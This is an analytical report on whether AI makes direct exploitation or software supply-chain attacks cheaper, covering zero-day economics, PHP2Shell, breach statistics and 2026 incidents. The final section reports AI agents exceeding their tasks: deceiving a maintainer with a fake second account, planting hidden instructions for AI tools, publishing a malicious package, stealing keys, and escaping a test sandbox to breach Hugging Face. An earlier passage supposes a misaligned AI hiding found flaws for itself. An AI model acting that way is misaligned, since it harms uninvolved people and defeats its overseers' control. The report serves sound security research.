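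PyPI made a smaller change in July. *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) explains that the registry no longer accepts additions to older releases, which prevents someone with a stolen credential from corrupting a version that users have trusted for years. The change appears to cause honest developers little trouble, since only 56 of the 15,000 most popular packages had added files that late to support the newest version of Python.

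Such measures can work without stopping every attack. If they cut *R* from 1.6 to 0.8, a worm that would have kept spreading dies out.

Safer defaults still leave gaps. GitHub introduced its safer pipeline setting in June, but AsyncAPI was compromised through the same kind of mistake in mid-July. The malicious code added to its package ran when a program loaded the package, so blocking set-up scripts would not have stopped it. Both AsyncAPI and TanStack had also adopted "trusted publishing", in which a pipeline gets a short-lived credential for each release instead of storing a permanent one. The attackers had the pipelines request those credentials for them.

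Central systems can have flaws of their own. Adebayo (2026) reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* that npm identified a trusted project by its name instead of its permanent number, and that GitHub took almost four months to fix this after researchers reported it. The exposed packages had only about 10 million downloads in total, so most were probably obscure, but a similar flaw affecting popular packages would be far more serious.

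Staged publishing, which npm introduced in May 2026, is the change most likely to stop attacks like those on TanStack and AsyncAPI. The pipeline can prepare a release, but a maintainer must approve it with a second form of identification before users can install it. According to InfoQ (2026), the security researcher Adnan Khan urged everyone who publishes on npm to turn it on, while a critic on Hacker News called it a "band aid". Staged publishing is optional, and it works only if the maintainer checks what they are approving.

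Staged publishing would also not have stopped Jia Tan, who could have approved the malicious release as a maintainer. If it becomes standard, attackers who rely on hijacking pipelines will lose much of their reach, but patient insiders won't. That would make patience more valuable in supply-chain attacks, but it could also lead attackers in a hurry to exploit their victims' systems directly.

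## Whether AI makes zero-days cheaper still

Premise 4 is that AI cuts the cost of direct exploitation by a smaller factor (*d*) than the cost of supply-chain compromise (*s*). Most of the evidence so far concerns *s*. The main cost of direct exploitation has been finding an unpatched flaw and building a working exploit, and AI got much better at both in 2026.

### What zero-days used to cost

Before AI, someone who found a zero-day could often keep it for years. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017), a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, covered more than 200 zero-days from 2002 to 2016. They lasted 6.9 years on average, and the median time to build a working exploit after finding a flaw was 22 days, according to Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017). A quarter of the flaws lasted less than a year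 and a half and a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years, according to Technology Decisions' *Zero-day software vulnerabilities revealed*. Nothing about a flaw indicated in advance whether it would be short-lived or long-lived.

A constant hazard rate of about 0.145 a year would produce almost the same pattern. At that rate, a zero-day saved for as long as the xz operation lasted would have about a 70% chance of still working. In another study, RAND found that flaws in IT infrastructure had shorter lives, about 1,100 days on average. But that study used a public catalogue, which leaves out flaws that nobody has reported yet.

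Exploits were expensive mainly because they were valuable and scarce, and labour accounted for much less of the price. *RAND Zero Days Thousands of Nights* (blkstone, 2017) quotes a passage about one research firm that charged three to five times the prices published by Zerodium, a company that bought and sold exploits. AI therefore saves attackers money on the search if they find flaws themselves, but those who buy flaws save only if AI increases the supply enough to lower prices.

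### Flaws that AI found in 2026

At the start of 2026, AI was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 found 112 bugs in the Firefox browser, all of them real. But when it tried to turn flaws in one part of Firefox into working exploits, it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, produced 181 working exploits in the same experiment.

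If each attempt cost the same, exploits became about 90 times cheaper with the newer model. The saving is smaller if that model costs more to run, and Firefox's developers had already fixed these particular flaws. Still, the saving is far larger than for Jia Tan's patches, where AI cut the estimated cost by about half.

The searches were cheap. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, or roughly $500 per finding. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video program, cost about $10,000. Human experts checked 198 of Mythos Preview's reports and gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating in 89% of them.

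Most findings don't give an attacker access, however. The worst flaw Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, a 27-year-old bug, only let an attacker crash machines. In the Linux kernel, it found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but the kernel's layers of defence kept it from exploiting any of them remotely, even after several thousand scans. The Linux exploits it did write require the attacker to be on the machine already. But in FreeBSD, another operating system, it took several hours to find and exploit a 17-year-old flaw that gave anyone on the internet complete control of servers running a common file-sharing service.

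Anthropic says the model found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and browser, almost all without human help. Carlini and colleagues describe engineers with no security training who asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had one by morning. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they worried most about the model's ability to combine steps into a complete attack. Partly for that reason, Anthropic first gave the model to a limited group of companies and open-source developers so they could fix their software.

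### From a published fix to an attack

AI also helps attackers exploit flaws that already have a fix, since the fix reveals where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known flaws in Linux. The model picked out 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them.

In July 2026 the developers of WordPress, software that many websites run on, fixed a flaw called wp2shell. Brandefense, a security company, estimates that a working exploit was public less than six hours later. Attackers were using the flaw within two days, according to Searchlight Cyber, which had discovered it. Both intervals are far shorter than RAND's median of 22 days. But some flaws are much easier to exploit than others, and attackers began using Log4Shell almost immediately in 2021, without modern AI.

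Cooldowns protect users from corrupted releases, but they also delay fixes for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Someone who waits seven days before installing any new version would have been exposed to wp2shell for at least five days after attacks began. A project can exempt security fixes from the wait, but that gives an attacker with a stolen account a reason to label a corrupted release as a security fix. If AI makes known flaws more dangerous, users will install updates sooner, which will help supply-chain attackers.

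### PHP2Shell

The largest test of these changes came in October 2026, with two flaws in PHP, the programming language that runs about 70% of websites. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the first signs of the more serious flaw appeared in 2024, when a developer noticed that PHP could corrupt its own memory if a request used too much of it, but nobody found a practical way to exploit this. Each possible fix had drawbacks, and the security team, which decided by consensus, kept stalling over which to choose.

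On July 30, 2026, the security firm Calif began an audit of PHP. Twelve days later it reported a flaw and a way to take over servers through it. OpenAI independently reported the same flaw that day. On August 24, Google-owned Wiz reported another way to exploit it. OpenAI says its ChatGPT Sol model helped find the flaw (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*).

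So three teams found the same flaw within two weeks. That kind of overlap was much rarer in the older browser data that Axelrod and Iliev cited. But the PHP discoveries were less independent than they look. Calif was working under an OpenAI programme, so its researchers and OpenAI's may have used the same models, and all three teams were searching the same very prominent target.

The PHP project had a fix ready 71 days after the first report, and the largest web hosts received it early. On October 20, two days before the planned release, the flaws' identification numbers began circulating online, and the project published the fix the next day. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, judges that the flaws had largely stayed secret. But Amazon found attempts to exploit them starting on October 17. The attackers had either obtained the details or found the flaws themselves.

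*PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported on October 22 that Cloudflare had counted millions of exploitation attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that none had worked. Conditions had seemed ideal for mass exploitation. *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026) cites a count that day by the internet-scanning company Censys, which found more than 41 million PHP services on affected versions and only about a million on fixed ones.

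Most of the published exploits worked only in laboratory conditions, because real servers use memory randomisation, a standard defence that places a program's data at unpredictable locations in memory. The security company VulnCheck found a way around this but said it was far from easy. Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at the security company Expel, told Greig that the defence hindered mass exploitation but wasn't a significant barrier to successful attacks. In April, Carlini and colleagues had expected AI to weaken defences that merely make exploitation tedious, but expected hard barriers such as memory randomisation to remain important.

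Some targeted attacks did succeed. The security company GreyNoise had seen at least six successes by October 29, according to *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026). Another company, Dream, described a suspected Chinese campaign against firewalls that run PHP. The attacker began with about 19,000 firewalls on the internet, chose 240 by country and software version, and broke into 24. It planted a backdoor on 22 of them and went no further, but it pursued the other two, which seemed to belong to an organisation affiliated with the U.S. government.

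That is a narrower selection than the SolarWinds intruders made, even though the flaw affected tens of millions of services. Attackers can design a backdoor to work the same way on every machine, but an exploit for a flaw like this has to suit each machine's software and settings. The firewall attacker had prepared separate exploit profiles for different versions, and Dream found signs that the attacker had used Claude Code and two Chinese AI models. If agents can do this tailoring cheaply, flaws like PHP2Shell will give attackers access to many more systems.

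In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asks whether the security industry overreacted. The small number of known break-ins doesn't show that it did, because early patching by the large hosts may have prevented many others, and an intruder who only leaves a backdoor is hard to notice. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports OpenAI's claim that AI found the flaws before attackers did. That may be right, but an attacker who had secretly known about one of them for years would have left little evidence.

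### Whether flaws will run out

If defenders use AI to find and fix flaws first, attackers may eventually have fewer to exploit. The number available at any time is roughly the number developers introduce each year multiplied by the years each one lasts. If developers add ten exploitable flaws a year to a product and each lasts 6.9 years, about 69 are available. If AI cut that lifespan to six months, five would be. Faster AI-assisted programming could offset some of this gain. If it tripled the number of new flaws, 15 would be available.

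Someone has to find a flaw, someone has to fix it, and users have to install the fix before the flaw is gone. AI has sped up finding flaws much more than fixing them or installing the fixes, and a person still works on every fix. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, developers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws it had found. The PHP Foundation says its security team has published 15 flaws since July 1 but also had to work through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

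Fixes can also be incomplete. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported on November 19 that PHP had fixed seven more critical flaws, one of them left by an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell. Four days later, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) described another flaw that reopened the same line of attack. These discoveries could mean that PHP is running out of serious flaws, or that it had many more than anyone thought.

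Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit most in the long run. They compare AI with fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge amounts of random input until it crashes. Fuzzers became an important part of defence, although people once feared they would help attackers. The comparison supports limited optimism, because fuzzers didn't find every flaw. Mythos Preview found one in FFmpeg that they had missed for 16 years.

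Defenders also don't always find flaws before attackers do. Webhosting.today's *The cPanel zero day was active for 64 days before anyone knew* (2026) reports that attackers may have been exploiting a flaw in cPanel, which web hosts use to manage their servers, from February 23, 2026. The public warning came on April 28. Accounts of the timing differ. One industry source said cPanel first responded to a report of the flaw by saying nothing was wrong.

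### Cheap flaws that do not last

For an attacker who needs broad access once, the price of a flaw matters more than how long it lasts. If an AI-run infiltration costs $105,000 and has a 5% chance of success, as estimated earlier, each success costs $2.1 million. The OpenBSD runs cost $20,000 per search. At that price, direct exploitation is cheaper if more than about one search in 100 finds a flaw that opens as many systems as an infiltration would. A search also takes days, while Jia Tan took more than a year to win a maintainer's trust. So direct exploitation probably beats slow infiltration for this attacker, and premise 4 looks wrong for that comparison. The comparison with account thefts and pipeline hijacks is closer, since they are also quick and AI makes them cheaper too.

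An attacker who wants to keep entering new systems for years must replace each flaw when defenders fix it. The attacker's yearly cost is the price of a working exploit divided by the exploit's lifetime. The figures below are invented, apart from the 6.9-year lifetime.

| Situation | Cost of an exploit | Lifetime | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $100,000 | 6.9 years | About $14,500 |
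| AI helps attackers only | $10,000 | 6.9 years | About $1,450 |
| AI also speeds up patching | $10,000 | 3 months | $40,000 |
| Patching is very fast and flaws are scarce | $50,000 | 1 month | $600,000 |

In the third case, each exploit costs a tenth of what it did, but a year of access costs nearly three times as much. A planted position that cost $2.1 million and lasted five years would cost $420,000 a year, so it is cheaper only in the fourth case. Isosceles predicted a shift of this kind.

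This sum somewhat overstates the cost of direct exploitation, because fixing a flaw doesn't remove intruders who have already used it. The firewall attacker could have kept its access to 22 machines after their owners installed the PHP fix. An attacker that doesn't want to reach more systems may therefore need only one exploit.

AI tools that find honest mistakes in code may also find flaws that an infiltrator planted to look like honest mistakes. The infiltrator may still keep the trusted position, so thorough patching increases the value of being an insider more than the value of any particular backdoor.

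A spy agency is the most likely to pay for such a position, while most criminals can use a cheap flaw once and look for another. A misaligned AI might not need a separate search if its developers already use it to find flaws, because it could report most of them and keep a few for itself. But other models searching the same code might find those few, as the overlapping PHP discoveries suggest, so the AI would have to use them first.

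### What would settle the question

Researchers could test premise 4 by tracking the cost and lifetime of exploits for popular software. Anthropic has published search costs, but RAND's data on exploit lifetimes predate capable AI, so someone would have to repeat that study on recent flaws. Direct exploitation will get cheaper even for patient attackers if costs keep falling faster than lifetimes, but if lifetimes fall faster, those attackers will have more reason to corrupt software. Researchers would also need to measure the cost of supply-chain attacks, including failed ones.

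They could also estimate how many flaws remain by having two teams search the same program separately. Suppose one team finds 40 flaws, the other finds 50, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about half of all the flaws. That suggests a total of about 100, and the teams found 70 between them, so about 30 remain. The teams should use different models, because two copies of one model would tend to find and miss the same flaws, which would make the estimate too low.

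The remaining unknown is how quickly users install fixes. Censys is counting PHP services that still run affected versions. If most of the 41 million services are still vulnerable in the spring of 2027, finding PHP2Shell quickly will have done little to shorten the time attackers can use it.

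## What human attackers have chosen so far

We can also test Premise 4 against attackers' choices. If direct exploitation is the better way into many computers, attackers who could use either route should mostly have chosen it. The latest yearly figures are for 2025, before AI became good at writing exploits, so they show what people chose when they did most of the work themselves. In *M-Trends 2026*, the Google-owned security company Mandiant (2026) does not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches, although attackers were using it.

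### How intrusions begin

Two yearly studies sort intrusions by how the attacker first got in. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026) covers more than 22,000 data breaches from the year to October 2025. Verizon, a telecoms company, collects cases from many contributors and counts an event as a breach only if it has confirmed that data reached someone unauthorized. Mandiant's study uses the company's own investigations from 2025, and its percentages exclude cases where the way in was unknown.

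| First step | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a flaw | 31% | 32% |
| Phishing by email (Verizon includes text messages) | 16% | 6% |
| Live deception, usually by phone | 6% | 11% |
| Stolen credentials | 13% | 9% |
| Access that another intruder had already gained | No figure | 10% |
| Malicious or compromised websites | No figure | 8% |
| Insiders | Left out | 6% |
| Third-party compromise | Measured separately | 5% |
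| Other | No figure | 13% |

Software supply-chain compromise has no row of its own. Mandiant lists it only among additional methods, such as password guessing, so it probably makes up part of the 13%.

Exploited flaws rank first in both studies, and Verizon's figure rose from 20% in one year. AI probably had little to do with the rise, because the data predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws, as Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out. Slow patching is a better explanation. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that CISA lists as known to be exploited, down from 38% the year before.

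Attackers often didn't need new flaws. Verizon looked at 991 flaws on CISA's list that attackers had targeted in the past year. They were using nearly half of them almost every day, and 80% of those dated from before 2024. An attacker who can get into thousands of networks through a three-year-old flaw has little reason to spend two years gaining a maintainer's trust.

The pattern is different for cloud systems. Attackers got in through exploits in only 6% of the cloud intrusions Mandiant investigated, compared with 23% through voice phishing and 17% through third-party compromise, according to SecurityWeek.

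### What "third-party involvement" covers

Verizon also found that third parties were involved in 48% of breaches, up from 30% a year earlier, which seems to suggest that attackers favour the supply chain. Its press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), calls these "third-party supply chain breaches", which could mislead readers into thinking that attackers corrupt software in nearly half of all cases.

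The category is much wider than that. Suppose one of the hospitals that run Wardbook loses its patient records. Verizon would count the breach as third-party if:

- the attacker exploited an honest mistake in Wardbook;
- the attacker corrupted a Wardbook update;
- another company stored the records, and the attacker took them from there;
- the attacker broke into a supplier and used its connection to the hospital.

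Only the corrupted update is a supply-chain compromise. According to ASIS International, Alex Pinto, who leads the research, said after the 2025 edition that the number includes software vulnerabilities because a customer's choice of vendor affects whether the customer is vulnerable.

Ordinary exploits make up a large part of the 48%, because Verizon counts most breaches that involved a single exploited flaw as vendor involvement. If more than half of the 31% are counted this way, all other kinds of vendor involvement make up less than about a third of all breaches, and corrupted software would be only part of that.

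Mandiant's "third-party compromise" is narrower, covering cases where an intruder takes over one organisation's accounts or systems and uses them to reach others. Even this doesn't require corrupted software. In 2025, for example, attackers stole access tokens from Salesloft Drift, a sales tool, and used them to copy its customers' data out of Salesforce. The theft reached many organisations through one without being a supply-chain compromise, so an attacker who wants that kind of reach has more than two routes to choose from.

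### Frequency and preference

Supply-chain compromise can be rare overall and still be the preferred method for attackers with an unusual aim. Suppose, with invented figures, that 990 attackers want money from anyone who will pay and ten want files from one well-guarded ministry. If the 990 exploit flaws and the ten corrupt a supplier's software, supply-chain compromise accounts for only 1% of attacks, even though all ten attackers who want the files prefer it.

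Both studies also count victims, so one attacker's choice of method can be counted many times. In 2025, a group using the Clop name exploited a zero-day in Oracle's business software, and every victim in the data adds to the share for exploits. Mandiant encountered that campaign's malware more often than any other family that year. Verizon has expanded its bulk collection of data from large public extortion and espionage campaigns, which probably makes this effect stronger.

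Supply-chain attacks also look rarer than they are because their victims can be counted in other categories. Suppose a corrupted package steals keys from 200 companies, and the attacker uses the keys a month later. Mandiant typically classifies a case as stolen credentials when the first sign of trouble is a login with valid credentials. Unless investigators trace the keys back to the package, they will record 200 cases of stolen credentials. If the attacker breaks in and then sells the access to an extortion gang, the case becomes a "prior compromise". TeamPCP sold credentials that it stole in 2026, so its victims may appear in both categories in next year's figures.

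Mandiant's figures limit how large this error could be, if its investigators recorded exploits and phishing correctly. Stolen credentials, prior compromise, third-party compromise and "other" add up to 37% of intrusions. If all of these had begun with corrupted software, supply-chain attacks would narrowly outnumber exploits. That is very unlikely, because criminals get many passwords from malware on people's computers, and some prior compromises must have begun with exploits. If one in ten began with corrupted software, supply-chain attacks would account for just under 4% of intrusions.

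Stolen credentials matter far more once an attack is under way than as a way in. They appeared at some point in 39% of the breaches Verizon studied, three times as often as they were the first step. Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) found that weaknesses in logins and permissions were a factor in almost 90% of the company's investigations. A supply-chain attack that collects credentials therefore gives the attacker something useful for almost any later intrusion.

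### Zero-days in 2025

*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. The Google researchers define a zero-day as a flaw that attackers exploited before a fix was publicly available. They can count only flaws that somebody detected and disclosed.

This is a count of flaws, so it can't be compared directly with a count of breaches or malicious packages. Clop used one zero-day to breach all its Oracle victims, while some attackers needed three or more flaws to get into a single phone.

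Google could attribute 42 of the 90 zero-days, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*. It linked 18 of those 42 to commercial surveillance vendors, which sell spying tools and focus on phones and browsers. Their customers generally want to watch particular people, so these 18 are weak evidence about how attackers get broad access.

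The yearly total has stayed between 60 and 100 for several years, which fits Isosceles's explanation for the lack of operations like xz. Mandiant also estimates that in 2018 attackers began exploiting a flaw, on average, 63 days after its fix came out, and that by 2025 they began seven days before. Attackers were therefore getting quicker at direct exploitation well before AI could do much of it.

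### Spies

State espionage groups like to enter through firewalls and other devices at the edge of a network. Just over half of the zero-day exploitation that Charrier and colleagues attribute to these groups targeted edge devices or security products. Chinese groups, the most active, used at least ten zero-days in 2025.

Edge devices suit a spy's priorities. A flaw in a popular firewall opens many networks, and the spy can choose among them. Most of these devices can't run the software that companies use to detect intruders, so the risk of exposure is low. A corrupted update can reach a similar number of networks, but it gives the spy less choice of victim.

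The spies then stay for a long time. Espionage intrusions went undetected for a median of 122 days, compared with 14 days across all of Mandiant's investigations. Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor used by a suspected Chinese group, lasted 393 days on average. These spies used their patience to keep access after they had broken in. An AI with the same aim could do likewise, so patience alone does not give it a reason to prefer supply-chain attacks.

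Apart from attacks on open-source packages and developer tools, Vanderlee and Carrera found only a handful of supply-chain compromises in 2025 and early 2026, most of them espionage with deliberately few targets. In one, which lasted from June to December 2025, intruders compromised the servers that delivered updates for the text editor Notepad++. Google saw affected organisations only in South Korea and France. These groups seem to have chosen suppliers more to reach particular customers than to reach many.

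### North Korean groups

North Korean groups depend much more on deceiving people. Charrier and colleagues attributed five zero-days to them in 2024 and none in 2025, when the supply-chain theft brought in an estimated $1.4 billion. More than half of the 2025 zero-days have no known user, so North Korean groups may have used some of them. But the theft began when the attackers deceived a developer, as did the axios hijack a year later.

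Attackers also take jobs under false or stolen identities. Insiders were behind 6% of the intrusions in Mandiant's figures, and most of those insiders were North Korean IT workers. Half of these workers went undetected for more than about four months, and several for more than a year.

These workers are the closest thing in the statistics to a false contributor, and they have a large advantage over Jia Tan because their employers pay them. In the earlier model of waiting, their running cost *c* is negative, so each extra month brings in money. A false contributor to an unpaid open-source project earns only trust, so someone who can keep up a false identity for two years may do better to apply for a job.

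### Criminals

Criminals often use access that another intruder has already gained. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) reports that this was the most common starting point for ransomware attacks, accounting for 30% of cases. The handover from one group to the next sometimes took less than 30 seconds.

Financially motivated groups used nine of the zero-days that Charrier and colleagues counted, almost as many as the Chinese spies did. Clop, the clearest case of criminals seeking broad access, has repeatedly chosen zero-days in business software.

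When criminals do corrupt software, they tend to spread it more widely than spies do. Vanderlee and Carrera describe two suspected criminal cases in which attackers compromised software behind consumer websites. The attackers used car dealers' sites to trick visitors into installing malware, and online shops to steal card details. The $1.4 billion theft is a large exception because it targeted a single customer.

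Spies and criminals can also use the same flaw for different purposes. After attackers found a zero-day in Microsoft's SharePoint in 2025, suspected Chinese spies mostly explored the networks they entered and secured a foothold, while one criminal group used the flaw to deploy ransomware. An attacker's aim may affect what they do with access more than how they get it.

As of early 2026, AI doesn't seem to have changed these habits much. Verizon worked with Anthropic to study 793 attackers whom Anthropic had caught misusing its models between March 2025 and February 2026. Of the methods of first entry they wanted help with, 44% involved phishing and 32% exploiting flaws. But Anthropic rated fewer than 1% of these people as a high or critical risk. The skilled groups that might attempt another xz are probably missing from the sample, because they either avoid closely watched services or hide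 their purpose better.

### The cases nobody sees

All these figures leave out attacks that nobody noticed, and a successful slow infiltration might be among the hardest to notice. As an invented example, suppose investigators record 32 intrusions through exploits for every one through a slow supply-chain attack. If they detect half of the exploit intrusions but only 5% of the supply-chain attacks, the true numbers are 64 and 20. Exploits would still be more common, but by about three to one instead of 32 to one.

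The data on exploits have gaps too. Mandiant notes many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days. When they discover an intruder who has been inside for 393 days, they usually cannot tell how the intruder got in, and the case drops out of the percentages. The figures can therefore miss spies who entered through a firewall just as easily as those who entered through an update. Charrier and colleagues also think their count of zero-days in edge devices is too low, because few of those devices can record an attack.

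An attacker who uses many systems is much more likely to be noticed. If each victim has a 1% chance of noticing and reporting the intrusion, independently of the others, an attacker with ten victims has a 90% chance of escaping notice. With 100 victims the chance is 37%, and with 1,000 it is about one in 23,000. So the cases missing from the record are probably mostly narrow ones. Those cases could greatly change our picture of what spies prefer, but they are less likely to include an attacker who used broad access for long.

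This reasoning doesn't cover access that an attacker has gained but not used. A locked backdoor like the one in xz could be on a million servers without giving each server's operator something to notice. If anyone is saving such a backdoor for a crisis, it won't appear in intrusion statistics until they use it.

### Quick attacks multiplied, but no second xz appeared

Quick attacks on open-source software became much more common during this period. Vanderlee and Carrera report that the number of malicious packages recorded by OpenSSF rose by 1,444% from 2024 to 2025. This overstates the growth in successful attacks, because a package that nobody installs counts as much as axios, and better searching also raises the total. But they are highly confident that very large campaigns also became more common, and they expect other attackers to copy these campaigns.

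No other operation like xz seems to have become public in the same period. In the campaigns that Vanderlee and Carrera describe, attackers exploited misconfigured pipelines, tricked developers and compromised servers. Attackers apparently found that they could corrupt open-source software without years of preparation.

The absence of another xz is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because such operations take years. Someone who read about Jia Tan in April 2024 and began a copy at the same pace would not have released a backdoor until about August 2026. The absence also rules out little statistically. If such operations were discovered at random at a steady rate of 1.1 a year, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none between the end of March 2024 and early December 2026. If defenders catch only one in ten, eleven a year could be reaching the backdoor stage without contradicting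 the public record.

How well these choices predict an AI's depends on why human attackers avoided slow infiltration. If they lacked the labour, as premise 2 states, their choices are a poor guide to what an AI with plenty of it would do. That explanation works for small criminal groups. It is less convincing for governments, which could afford the labour but, as far as anyone can tell, mostly exploited firewalls because that was easier. An AI would have the same easier option as long as flaws remain plentiful.

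Cheap AI labour may still lead some governments to try more infiltrations, since they could run these alongside their other attacks. An operation that began in early 2026 would not release its backdoor until mid-2028 at Jia Tan's pace, or mid-2027 if AI cut the preparation to a year and a half.

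## What AI agents did when they chose a route

In four incidents in 2026, people gave AI agents a task without specifying how to do it, and the agents chose their own routes. Two agents tried to corrupt software that others install. A group of agents flooded a package registry, and hundreds more broke into a company directly.

### An attack on the wrong project

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well AI models could break into simulated company networks. It ran seven models 122 times on two versions of the exercise and gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools. AISI found that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

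Counted by run, that is 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) and one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3%). But AISI has not shown that it tested the two models under the same conditions, as The Hacker News points out in *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). The runs also affected one another, because some agents found and used accounts that others had left behind.

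In the most serious run, which lasted 34.5 hours, a Mythos 5 agent searched the internet for words connected with the exercise and found myNetwork, a real open-source network-scanning program. The project matched by coincidence and had nothing to do with AISI or the test. According to Gooding, the agent wrongly concluded that a machine inside the simulated network would automatically install the project's next release. It therefore tried to get malicious code into that release.

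The agent proposed a working bug fix with malicious code hidden in it. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas looking for portfolio projects, noticed the code and posted a public warning. The agent denied the accusation, then used a second account, posing as an engineer in Germany, to vouch for the change and press the maintainer to accept it. Demir told Reuters, in a story carried by Carrier Management, that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing an innocent person. He checked his suspicions with Anthropic's Claude chatbot and stood by his warning, and the maintainer rejected the change.

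During the same run, the agent also replaced its malicious code twice after people challenged it, sent five file transfers under invented names, and left hidden instructions for other developers' AI coding tools. Success would not have helped it because, as The Hacker News notes, the code would have reached people who worked on the program or downloaded its installers, none of whom had any connection to the simulated network.

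This kind of deception has become cheap. At the $420 per agent workday estimated earlier, the attempt's 34.5 hours of work would cost about $1,800. If one in 100 such attempts worked, each success would cost about $180,000, compared with $2.1 million for a slow infiltration. But a project that fell for such a hurried attempt would probably have far fewer users than xz.

### A package on PyPI

Mythos 5 also attacked real systems in one of Anthropic's own tests, described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The agent had to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. The exercise included a document with instructions for the company's staff to install a package that did not exist on PyPI. The agent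 decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the target to install it.

In a longer assessment published in September, Anthropic counts 1,881 actions in the run. The agent settled on its plan within the first 70 and published the package more than 1,300 actions later. In between, it spent most of its time trying to register an account, and at one point it looked for money to pay for a phone number.

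PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour. By then it had run on 15 real systems, but Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, which the agent used to get into that company's live database. The agent was preparing another malicious package when its session timed out.

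A package with no users gives an attacker very little reach unless someone already plans to install it. The 15 installations therefore provide almost no evidence of how many systems the agent could have reached through an established package such as axios. They do show that even defenders' scanners can give an attacker useful access.

### The RubyGems flood

RubyGems, the package registry for the Ruby programming language, received more than 2,000 packages from automated accounts on May 11 and 12, 2026, and closed registration to new users for four days. Many of the packages contained public pages from London councils' websites. Socket offered several possible explanations, including spam, an experimental worm and a program using the registry for storage.

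*OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, September 2026) attributed the flood to agents that OpenAI was running internally. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, and a detection tool classified samples of the code as entirely AI-written. The best evidence comes from another batch of packages in June. The agents behind that batch were fetching 49 of the same files as agents that had taken over a German wiki, and OpenAI had already confirmed that the wiki agents were its own.

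OpenAI has since confirmed that its agents were involved in the RubyGems incident but says their tasks were benign, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*. RubyGems says it cannot tell who wrote the packages.

The agents' tasks may well have been benign, since they seem to have been looking up public documents, but their methods were not. They ran their own code on the servers of RubyDoc.info, a site that automatically builds documentation for Ruby packages. They also used a previously unreported flaw to try to steal RubyGems users' API keys, which let a program act on a user's behalf. Kitts and colleagues do not know whether the theft worked or why the agents attempted it, because they have not seen the agents' reasoning.

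The agents flooded a registry with packages, but this was not a supply-chain compromise. SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations* reported that the target seemed to be RubyGems itself, not the people who install packages from it. Stolen keys could have led to a supply-chain compromise if they had let the agents publish under trusted developers' names.

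### The Hugging Face intrusion

The July attack on Hugging Face, the AI platform, was mostly direct exploitation. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in exploiting software flaws. The agents were trying to cheat on the test, not cause damage, according to Malwarebytes' *OpenAI explains how its AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026). Their test environment had no direct internet access, so they got out through a zero-day in Artifactory, a product that stores copies of packages from registries.

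The agents then needed a base for the attack. *Scoop* (Axios, 2026) reports that a customer of the cloud company Modal had exposed a service that let anyone on the internet run code. The agents used it to attack Hugging Face. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026), which summarises the company's timeline, says that once inside, they stole a credential and used it to explore the internal network. They eventually copied the data they were looking for.

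Malwarebytes lists supply-chain probing among the agents' actions, but the agents did not depend on it. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that others download, so intruders there might have been able to corrupt what many organisations use. But the agents were trying to get data for their test, and corrupting other people's downloads would not have helped.

### The incidents compared

| | AISI test | PyPI package | RubyGems flood | Hugging Face intrusion |
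|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Break into a simulated network | Find hidden information on a fictional company's machine | Apparently, look up public documents | Exploit software flaws in a test |
| Route | Attempted supply-chain compromise | Malicious package in a public registry | Misuse of a registry and attempted theft of keys | Zero-day, exposed service and stolen credentials |
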